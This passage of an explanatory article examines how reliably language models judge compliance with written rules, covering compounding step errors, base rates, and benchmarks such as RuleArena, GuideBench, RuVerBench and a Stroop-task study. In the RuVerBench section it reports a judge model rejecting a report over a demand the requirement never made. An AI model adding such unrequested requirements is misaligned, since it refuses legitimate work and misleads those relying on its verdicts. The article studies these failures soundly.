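|---|---|---|
| meets all three conditions | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| breaks one condition | 97.0% | 99.0% |
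| breaks two conditions | 97.0% | 99.99% |

The judge approves a claim that breaks only the weekly limit if it miscounts but gets the amount and the category right, which happens 0.01 · 0.99 · 0.99 = 0.98% of the time. It refuses a good claim if it gets any of the three steps wrong. Under an "and" rule, most step errors therefore lead to wrong refusals. An "or" rule has the opposite effect. If a claim qualified by meeting any one of the three conditions, the judge would approve 3.0% of the claims that meet none, but refuse only one in a million claims that meet all three.

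A count with a limit hides errors too. Suppose all 75 entries in the log date from the same week. The judge includes a colleague's entry by mistake if it gets the name wrong and the week right (0.4975% of the time), and it misses one of the employee's own entries if it gets either test wrong (0.9975%). The results depend heavily on how many claims she has filed:

| Her claims that week | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict is wrong |
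|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | 0.6% |
| 2 | complies | 5% |
| 3 | complies | 29% |
| 4 | does not comply | 3% |
| 5 | does not comply | 0.07% |

In every row, the judge has the same 53% chance of making at least one mistake. If she has one claim, the judge would have to wrongly count three of her colleagues' entries to change the verdict, but if she has three claims, one extra entry is enough. Wrong refusals at three claims are about ten times as common as wrong approvals at four, because the judge could wrongly include any of her colleagues' 72 entries but could miss only four of hers.

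A company can't work out the error rate on verdicts from the error rate on individual steps unless it knows how its rule combines the steps and how many of its cases fall near a limit.

### When violations are rare

Wrong refusals matter more when nearly everyone follows the rule. Suppose a company checks 10,000 records, of which 1% are violations, with a judge that is right 95% of the time on both violations and compliant records. The judge flags 95 of the 100 violations but also 495 of the 9,900 compliant records, so only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are correct.

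In general, if a share x of the records are violations, and the judge flags a share t of the violations and a share f of the compliant records, then

share of flags that are real = t · x / (t · x + f · (1 − x))

When violations are rare (small x), the false alarm rate f affects the share of flags that are real far more than the detection rate t does. Catching all 100 violations would raise that share only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 28%. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

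The judge is still useful as a filter, because only five of the 9,410 records it doesn't flag are violations. But the company can't treat a flag as a confirmed violation, so someone has to review all 590 flagged records.

This gets worse when a rule needs several steps. If each violation breaks one condition, the judge with three independent steps, each 99% accurate, catches 99 of the 100 violations but wrongly refuses 3.0% of the 9,900 good claims, or 294. Only about a quarter of its refusals are then correct.

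### Baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) has models write out their reasoning, so researchers can see which steps fail as well as whether the answer is right. It contains 816 problems based on 95 real rules. In 300 problems the model has to work out what passengers owe American Airlines for tickets and bags, and in another 300 it has to calculate a household's US income tax. In the remaining 216 it has to decide whether proposed transactions in the NBA, the North American basketball league, are allowed. The prompt includes the rules, which take up to 20,000 tokens. Each subject has three levels of difficulty, and the harder problems involve more bags, more tax forms, or more teams and players.

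Besides the accuracy of the final answer, Zhou and colleagues measure three things for each problem:

- recall, the share of the relevant rules that the model applied
- precision, the share of the rules it applied that were relevant
- application correctness, the share of the rules it applied that it carried out correctly

The table gives some of the results for prompts with one worked example.

| Problems | Model | Recall | Application correctness | Right answers |
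|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, easiest | GPT-4o | 88.5% | 92.2% | 32% |
| Baggage, hardest | GPT-4o | 79.8% | 83.5% | 5% |
| Baggage, easiest | o1-preview | 91.1% | 97.1% | 63% |
| Baggage, hardest | o1-preview | 92.9% | 96.1% | 46% |
| Tax, easiest | GPT-4o | 100% | 97.5% | 57% |
| Tax, middle | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 97.5% | 7% |
| Tax, hardest | GPT-4o | 89.3% | 98.2% | 0% |

On the easiest tax problems, errors compound almost as if each step were independent. GPT-4o applied every relevant rule and carried out 97.5% of them correctly, but got only 57% of the answers right, about the result expected from 22 independent steps at 97.5% accuracy. Few errors are hidden, because a mistake in almost any line of a tax bill changes the total.

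On the harder tax problems, GPT-4o applied rules at least as well as before, but it left more of them out, and its right answers fell to zero. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose almost in line with recall, while its relation to the other two measures was unclear or far from linear. The main weakness was therefore in selecting the rules. The models mostly overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag, and they kept overlooking the same ones. Repeating an omission can do more harm than making all the errors in a few cases, because a model that always forgets one rule that every case needs can get every case wrong even with a recall of 90%.

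One bag in the test weighs 98 pounds and measures 64 inches. The overweight fee is $200, the oversize fee is $30, and the airline charges only the higher of the two. The model charged $230, adding the two fees instead of comparing them. Tests of single comparisons can't detect this kind of error, because the prompt already includes the instruction to compare.

Calculation errors were rarer. In one tax problem, a model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. The rules that models most often carried out wrongly were mainly ones that combine two or more earlier results. When Zhou and colleagues had the models write Python code and used its output as the answer, accuracy rose a lot but stayed far from perfect. Code adds up fees reliably, but the total is still wrong if the model leaves one out.

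The basketball problems are the most similar to a compliance check. The model must answer "yes" if everything is allowed, or else name the team and the transaction that break a rule. On the hardest level without a worked example, the six models applied only 25% to 42% of the relevant rules but still got 22% to 30% of the answers right. On tax problems, they applied far more of the relevant rules but got far fewer answers right. Masking probably explains the difference, since skipping a rule doesn't change the answer if the transaction satisfies that rule anyway. On the hardest basketball problems, a worked example led five of the six models to apply more of the relevant rules, but it lowered accuracy for five of the six. Llama 3.1 405B applied 46% of the relevant rules instead of 30%, and its accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. Perhaps applying more rules gave it more opportunities to find a violation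 that wasn't there, but this level has only 46 problems, so some of the drop may be chance.

Many of the basketball errors came from similar rules. A team whose payroll is under the league's salary cap may use one exception to sign a player for up to about $8.0 million, and a team over the cap may use another for up to about $12.8 million. One model gave the larger exception to a team under the cap.

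GPT-4o read the models' responses and recorded which rules they had applied, so the figures for recall and precision include its mistakes. A model may also have considered a rule without mentioning it, which would make recall look too low, particularly in basketball. All six models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between step accuracy and answer accuracy is still informative because it follows from the structure of the problems.

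### Right answers without the rules

A model can also reach the right verdict without using the rules. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,272 tasks with written guidelines, such as matching identical products across shops, auditing content and detecting false statements in a text. Language models drafted most of the material, including 537 rules, and human experts corrected the answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 87.3%, followed by GPT-4o at 86.5%.

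Diao and colleagues then removed the guidelines from GPT-4o's prompt, and it still got 80.9% of the tasks right from general knowledge. Adding the guidelines raised the score to 86.5%, a net gain of 5.6 points, which is less than a third of the 19.1% it got wrong without them. The 86.5% therefore overstates how well GPT-4o follows rules. The guidelines helped most in summarization, where they raised the score from 69.0% to 82.8%, and in price matching, where it rose from 74.7% to 84.8%. They added less than two points in the audit tasks.

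To separate rule-following from general knowledge, Diao and colleagues also had language models modify rules so that the correct response changed. Two shop listings can count as the same product under one version of the guidelines and as different products under another. A model that relies on general knowledge would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong. A company can test its own judge this way by lowering the limit in the rule from 75 to 65 euros. The judge should then refuse a 68.50 euro claim that it approved before. If it approves the claim under both limits, it isn't using the number in the rule.

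The scores were far lower on mathematical tasks with special rules. DeepSeek-R1 got 65.4% of them right, o1 48.1% and GPT-4o 13.5%. These tasks are probably harder to get right by luck or general knowledge, but there seem to be only 52 of them. Some of the lowest scores elsewhere have little to do with rules. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 0% in all three multiple-choice categories, while the version trained to follow instructions got between 67% and 96%. Random guessing would score above 0%, so the base model evidently failed to give answers in a usable form. These scores, like those in Zhou's test, are now out of date.

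### Do steps get less reliable as their number grows?

The calculation 0.99³ is right only if each step stays 99% accurate however many steps the judge has to carry out. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98% per step for a 20-step rule, the chance of getting every step right is 67% instead of 82%.

The January 2026 study *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* suggests that models meet each requirement less reliably when there are many, at least in writing tasks. It tested seven models with 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, each with one to 20 requirements. The main score is the share of requirements that a text meets. Compounding can't lower this score, because a text that misses one requirement of 20 still gets 95%. The researchers also balanced the prompts so that each requirement appeared about equally often in short and long lists. Yet nearly all the models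 met a smaller share when there were more than 15 requirements. The drop was larger for Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models. Between seven and 15 requirements, the scores rose and fell without a clear trend.

The order of the list also mattered. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were better at following requirements near the start, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude were better at following those near the end. Putting the most important rule first therefore does not reliably help.

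Failures on different requirements were often related. If two requirements each hold with probability p and the correlation between them is r, both hold with probability

p² + r · p · (1 − p)

If a model meets each of two requirements 80% of the time, it meets both 64% of the time if the results are independent, 72% if their correlation is 0.5, and 60% if it is −0.25. For DeepSeek-R1, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language had a correlation of 0.87, so it usually managed both or neither. For Qwen3, opening the text with a special marker and answering in JSON had a correlation of −0.53. For nearly all the models, reaching a readability target conflicted with using given keywords.

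These conflicts arise because one text has to meet all the requirements, and a judge reading a finished text doesn't have to reconcile them. The positive correlations could carry over to judging more easily, since a judge that misreads a text may get several answers about it wrong. Separate evidence is needed on how judges perform when they check several requirements in one call.

### One simple rule, forty times

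A judge may also have to apply the same step to a long list of cases. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan (2026) studied this with the Stroop task, a psychology test from the 1930s. The participant sees the names of colors in colored ink, such as "blue" in red, and has to name the ink color. People answer more slowly when the word and the ink color differ, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

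Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models saw images of lists of one to 40 words and had to either read the words or name the ink colors. The words matched their ink colors in some lists and differed from them in others, and some lists mixed the two. Two further conditions used ordinary office words and rows of X's.

*AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus press release, gives results for lists in which every word named a color different from its ink. GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colors correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words, then fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan gives lower figures for 40 words (1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude), which may come from the mixed lists. The release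 mentions similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 but gives no numbers.

GPT-4o must have become less reliable at each step as the list grew, because compounding errors can't explain this decline. The release counts seven correct colors out of ten as 70%, so the score seems to be the share of correct colors, which should stay at 91% for any length if each word is equally hard. Even if a list counted as correct only when every color was right, 91% at five words would imply 83% at ten and 47% at 40, well above what GPT-4o achieved.

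The models had mostly gone back to reading the words. Accuracy stayed excellent when words and inks matched, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. This is another case of masking, because a model that has stopped following the instruction still gives the right answer whenever "red" is printed in red, so a test with only matching words would not have revealed the problem.

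It is less clear whether the models lost track of the rule or misread the image. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave 23,338 Stroop images to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with short texts. With ten colors to choose from, CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink color 15.9% of the time. CLIP doesn't write a long answer during which it could forget an instruction, so the preference for words can arise when a model reads the image. But the models in Patel's experiment named the colors of the X's almost perfectly, so they could see the colors. GPT-4o also did well on five mismatched words, which would be unlikely if it had a constant preference for words.

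De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found a similar contrast that does not depend on this one task. On most of their tests, language models could hold more items in memory than people can, but did relatively worse when they also had to process the items.

None of this gives an error rate for compliance checks, which usually involve text. Patel told Dolan that few tasks have instructions that conflict with such a strong habit, and that models could probably learn to handle longer lists with more training. The closest equivalent in the expense example is a rule that contradicts ordinary usage, such as a policy that taxi rides don't count as travel. A judge might apply it correctly to the first few claims in a long batch and then go back to the usual meaning. A company can check for this by submitting 40 taxi claims in a single prompt, then submitting each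 of them in a separate prompt.

Patel also noted that models that ran code tended to solve the task perfectly, though some were inconsistent about using it. He regards running code as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. It is still a good solution for a company that only wants correct verdicts.

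## How accurate are models as judges of compliance with written requirements?

Error rates on single steps don't measure how often a judge reaches the wrong verdict. A judge can make an error in one step without changing its verdict, or reach the wrong verdict because it never found the relevant passage. Measuring wrong verdicts directly requires giving judges finished texts and written requirements, then comparing their verdicts with those of careful people or a program. Peng and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the RuVerBench benchmark.

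### Reports and coding records

RuVerBench has 2,458 items, each combining a text that a model produced, one requirement, and a human label for whether the text meets it. In 1,615 items, the text is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is the record of an AI agent working on a software project, including its messages, its commands and their results. These records average 49,400 tokens and have up to 180 turns. One requirement is that all the information in a report must fall between 2019 and 2023. Another is that the agent must read a file before editing it.

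The researchers left out requirements that were subjective, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions, so the expense rule would have to be split into three items. They also dropped about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Real company rules are often less clear-cut than the requirements that remained.

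The correct answer is "no" for 61% of the report items but only 17% of the coding items, so the scores are balanced accuracies, which Peng and colleagues computed for each of four categories of requirement and then averaged. Each of 18 models judged one requirement at a time, and all except Llama 3.1 8B used a reasoning mode. The table shows half of the models.

| Judge | Reports, overall | Format | Numbers | Coding, overall | Tools | Rules |
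|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 95.2 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
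| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 91.9 | 85.9 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

The "Numbers" column is closest to the elementary steps, since it covers counts, dates, time windows and numerical limits. The best judge scored 93.8 there, and the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.6, slightly more than the much larger Kimi K2.6. Most judges scored higher on these requirements than on those about logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 93.3 on numbers and 86.4 on logic.

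Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance on the reports, although it had answered 99.47% of the questions about four-item lists correctly, so high accuracy on short, isolated steps doesn't guarantee good verdicts on long texts. Llama was also the only judge that couldn't reason before answering, and the software assigned a random label to any answer it couldn't read, so Llama's score may partly reflect the format of its answers.

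Coding was harder for every judge except Llama. The evidence is scattered across a record seven times as long, and a requirement may apply to every command in it. "Tools" covers whether the agent used its software tools correctly, and "Rules" covers safety rules, project rules and the style of its messages.

The coding scores are less precise than one decimal place suggests. The tools category has about 92 items. If the answer is "no" for 17% of them, or about 16 items, changing the verdict on one of those moves the score by 3 points. The small sample may be why Llama beat Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B in that category. The same reasoning gives a standard error of roughly 2 points for the overall coding score, so GPT-5.4's lead of 2.9 points over Gemini could be luck. The standard error on reports is only about 0.7 points.

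### Half-met requirements and invented ones

Peng and colleagues examined wrong verdicts from the leading judges and found two common mistakes. In one, the judge treats partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. Gemini approved a report under the 2019–2023 rule because the report's stated time frame was right, but it missed older evidence in the report. Comparing a year with 2019 is easy, but the judge had to do it for every piece of evidence.

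A judge can also err by adding a demand that isn't in the requirement. For example, one report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, as required, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

Models can also follow ordinary habits instead of the written rule. One rule required all messages to the user to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved English messages because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is usually sensible, but it violated this rule.

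Two of the three leading judges were strict on one kind of text and lenient on the other. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions, or conditions that had never arisen, as requirements, but it was lenient on reports, where it accepted near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse, and Gemini was lenient on both. A company that picks a strict judge based on someone else's test may therefore get a lenient one. It can prevent some of these errors by writing the rule more fully. For instance, if hotel claims need an itemized bill, the rule can say that a claim without a hotel passes.

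### How much of the gap comes from wrong labels?

Two groups of people labelled every item independently, a team of hired annotators and a group of the researchers' own. They agreed on 90.4% of the items. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.808, where

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then rechecked every item on which the groups differed and fixed a final label. Against these final labels, the two groups averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding. Gemini's 94.7 and GPT-5.4's 89.4 are almost the same, which makes it tempting to conclude that the best judges have reached the human level and that the remaining errors are noise in the labels.

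The human scores can't support that conclusion, because the groups helped to make the labels. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the final label and both were scored as correct. When they disagreed on a yes-or-no item, exactly one was scored as correct. Their plain error rates therefore add up to the 9.6% of items on which they disagreed, or 4.8% each on average, however many labels are wrong.

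The agreement rate alone leaves a wide range for such shared mistakes. Suppose each group errs with probability e and the correlation between their errors is r. Then

- they disagree on a share 2 · (1 − r) · e · (1 − e) of the items
- they make the same mistake on a share e² + r · e · (1 − e)

With 9.6% disagreement, the second share is about 0.25% if the errors are independent, 1.6% if their correlation (r) is 0.2, and 5.9% if it is 0.5. A share of 5.9% would be enough to explain all of Gemini's apparent errors on reports.

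The overlap between judges' errors limits how many of those errors wrong labels can explain. If a label is wrong, most good judges will disagree with it and be marked wrong on the same item. But the errors of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. If this is the number of shared errors divided by the number that either judge made, two judges with equally many errors share about 28% of them on reports and 34% on coding. Wrong labels can therefore account for at most roughly a third of a top judge's errors, and probably less, because some shared errors will come from hard items. Even then, GPT-5.4's own mistakes would account for about 7 of the 10.6 points it lost on coding.

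The two groups behind the average also differed widely. On coding, the hired team scored 94.8 and the researchers' own group 86.2, with GPT-5.4 in between. The hired team's score suggests that trained people can still do better than the best judge on long records, although that score benefits from the same circularity. The labelling was also expensive, at an estimated cost of $10 per item, and took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

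### Stricter prompts and longer checklists

Some of the lenient verdicts might come from differences between the judges' and annotators' instructions. For reports, judges were to accept a text that adequately expressed the "main content" of a requirement, whereas annotators had to reject a text that left out a required number or qualifier. Peng and colleagues tested a stricter prompt, requiring explicit and complete coverage, on six models and a fifth of the items. Four of the models scored 2.5 to 4 points lower on reports with this prompt, so the difference in instructions probably isn't the main cause of the leniency.

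On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A more flexible prompt, which accepted equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six models. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is thin, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding and its score still changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. A fifth of the coding items also includes only about 29 whose answer is "no", and perhaps four of those concern tools. Changing one verdict among those four would shift the overall score by 3 points.

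Putting several requirements into one call saves money because the judge processes the long record only once. On reports, using four requirements per call changed the six models' accuracy by only −1.9 to +0.8 points. On coding, every model lost accuracy with four or five requirements. Seed 2.0 Pro lost 1.9 points with two requirements, 15.7 with four and 25.8 with five. Kimi lost 20 points with two and 31.3 with four, which would leave it close to random guessing.

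The exact sizes of the changes are unreliable for the same reason as before. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three requirements per call and lost 15.4 with four, which is hard to explain except as noise. But nearly every model lost 15 to 35 points, and losses that large and consistent can't be due to chance on four or five items. Compounding can't explain them either, because each verdict counts separately. The judges became less accurate on each requirement when they had to check several against the same long record. For a company whose judge reads long logs, checking one rule per call is safer.

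### When does voting help?

If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 = 97.2%

because the majority is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are. If the three votes are always identical, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the company has paid three times for one opinion.

Real judges are usually much closer to the second case. Yang and colleagues model this by letting the probability of a correct vote, q, vary from case to case. Let p be the average of q and ρ the correlation between votes on the same case. They give q a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters p · s and (1 − p) · s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. A majority of three is then right with probability 3 · E[q²] − 2 · E[q³], where E stands for the average over all cases. For a judge with 90%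 accuracy this gives:

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% |
| 0.3 | 92.7% |
| 0.7 | 90.4% |
| 0.95 | 90.0% |

The MiniMax judges in the study had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 on the LLMBar test set, and the Qwen3 judges had correlations close to the value in the last row. Voting barely helped in practice either. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

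Comparing how often a judge agrees with itself and with people also shows how little voting can add. Xie and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, the judge in their training scheme, check 664 rubric items from 100 mathematical solutions. It matched the labels of two of the researchers on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When they ran it ten times on each of ten solutions, its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. If that means two runs on the same item differ in 1.7% of comparisons, even unlimited votes could add at most 1.7 percentage points to its accuracy, though it disagrees with people on 10.7% of items. This is because a judge that is right on an item with probability q gives different verdicts on two runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Voting improves accuracy on that item only if q is above one half, and then it adds at most 1 − q, which is no more than 2q(1 − q).

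Voting can also do harm. If a judge is usually wrong about a case, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain. Peng and colleagues saw this with GPT-OSS-120B on coding, which gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. On a fifth of the items, most of its nine runs were wrong. Its accuracy on those items was 10.5% with one vote, 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. (With nine votes it was zero by definition, since the researchers used the same nine runs to pick out the items.)

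On coding, the other five models gained from voting, by at most 0.6 to 4.5 points depending on the model. On reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points. Most of the improvement came with the first three to five votes, the number Peng and colleagues suggest. They raised the sampling temperature for this experiment, which makes answers more random, so some of the noise that voting removed may have come from that change.

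Votes from different models look more promising, because the errors of the top three judges overlapped so little. If three judges are each wrong on 8% of reports and any two share 28% of their errors, each pair is wrong together on 2.2% of reports. The majority is wrong whenever at least two judges are, which happens on between 2.2% and 6.7% of reports, depending on how often all three are wrong at once. Any rate in that range would be better than a single judge's 8%, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by one model. Yang and colleagues tested mixed juries on other tasks, and these also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

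### Checking the judge with a program

When a requirement is countable, a program is a better standard for testing a model judge than human raters, who get tired and disagree with each other. Comparisons between model judges and programs seem to be rare, partly because of how researchers design benchmarks. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, for instance, uses only code to check countable requirements, so it doesn't measure how well its model judge would have counted.

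The largest comparison between a model judge and a rule-based program comes from *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a memory test. It asked 34 AI systems questions about long conversations with pictures, such as how many educational board games the user owns. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. The researchers then rescored 12,234 of these answers with fixed rules, covering every question type that a program could score. The judge marked 42.3% of them correct, 4.5 points more than the program's 37.8%.

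The last two columns of the table convert the published figures into error rates, treating the program as correct.

| Type of answer | Correct, by program | Correct, by judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 10.6% | 11.7% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Sum | 5.5% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Yes or no | 42.2% | 47.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Longer of two durations | 31.8% | 36.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
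| Date | 47.3% | 53.0% | 16.3% | 6.6% |
| Order of events | 15.0% | 27.5% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Refusal to answer | 73.8% | 78.1% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 2.6% |

The overall balanced accuracy is 94.3%, about the same as that of the best judge of research reports. The judge was most accurate with plain numbers and least accurate where an answer could be nearly right. For example, it sometimes gave a system the point for putting most of the events in the right order.

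However, the program rather than the judge probably made some of these errors. The correct answer to the question about durations is the letter A or B, and a large model is unlikely to mistake one for the other 7% of the time. Three systems fell out of the top ten when the program did the scoring, and all three write long justifications, which the program's rules rejected and the judge accepted. If the right letter was somewhere in the text, accepting the answer was more reasonable than rejecting it.

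A human check also suggests that the judge's real false positive rate on countable answers is lower than the rate in the table. Three people labelled 484 answers, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 93.6%. The judge was clearly lenient, with 29 false positives and 2 false negatives, but only three of the 29 came from the question types that cover counts, sums, dates, durations and order. Most came from short factual answers that were partly right and from hedged refusals.

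Ren and colleagues conclude that the judge's leniency doesn't change the top of their ranking. The first five systems stayed the same, but three of the first ten changed, and the rank correlation between the two scorings was 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). Anyone using a benchmark with this judge to choose between two similar systems could easily pick the wrong one.

This judge also had an easier task than one checking the expense rule, because it was given the correct count and only had to decide whether the answer matched. A compliance judge has to produce the count itself. The baseline in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a model to verify the number of words in a text, the length of every sentence, the required keywords, and whether the text starts and ends with the same word. Titles don't count toward the word limits,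 and one small violation anywhere fails the whole text. Checking sentence length alone in a 30-sentence text takes 30 counts and 30 comparisons. A judge that gets each sentence right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 30 right only 74% of the time, though small counting errors won't change its verdict if every sentence is well below the limit.

### Checking the judge with people

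When no program can check a requirement, people are the only standard for judging compliance, but high agreement with them can mean very little. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An assessment should cover four steps: whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) recorded whether each step was present and rated how thorough it was.

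The judges matched the students' yes-or-no labels 96% to 98% of the time. But the students found about 98% of the steps present, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The students agreed with each other on 97% of these labels, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14. Too few steps were missing to show whether a judge can spot a missing one. The judges and students differed more when more steps were missing. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 no guidance on legal method, the students found the lawfulness step in about 90% of its assessments and the judges found it in about 82%.

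When rating thoroughness from 1 to 5, the model judges agreed with each other more than the students did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.41 and the students 0.09. But the correlation between each judge's ratings and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' agreement reflects a pattern that models share rather than human judgment, and that the judges can't replace people.

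The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and it means that agreement between several judges doesn't prove they are right. The second half is harder to establish with these data, because the students agreed so little that their average is itself a noisy target. Under the usual formula for averaged ratings, agreement of 0.09 among three raters gives their average a reliability of 3 · 0.09 / (1 + 2 · 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that rated thoroughness perfectly would then correlate with their average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. By that standard, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 isn't so bad. Agreement was low partly because nearly all the students' ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree on. A test with some deliberately poor assessments would have revealed more about both the students and the judges.

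### Replacing the judge

Switching to a newer or larger judge model often made no measurable difference in the July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues. They compared Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on tasks where the judge picks the better of two responses or grades an answer. On LLMBar, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%, and the 32-billion version reached 67.8%. But on PandaLM, another set of paired responses, the largest version scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. None of the differences between one MiniMax release and the next were statistically significant.

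No judge was best on every test. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with 74.2%. Irrelevant features still misled the better judges, but less easily. Adding harmless filler to a response biased the MiniMax judges toward longer text in about 13% of cases, and the smallest Qwen3 in 55%.

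A weaker judge may also be good enough for some purposes, such as training. Xie and colleagues trained the same model with three judges and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 72.5% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 71.0% with the small Qwen3-4B and 70.9% with the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three results were higher than the 69.0% from a simpler scheme that gave each response a single rubric score. In training, the algorithm compares many responses to the same problem, so unrelated judge errors partly average out, but this doesn't help an employee whose claim the judge wrongly refuses.

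Neither study tested company rules, so their figures can't be used to predict the effect of a particular switch. But a company can use Yang and colleagues' method, which was to run both judges on the same cases and look only at those where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose it does this with 500 labelled claims, and the new judge corrects 12 of the old one's errors but makes 4 new ones. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the company would need more claims before it could be confident that the new judge is better.
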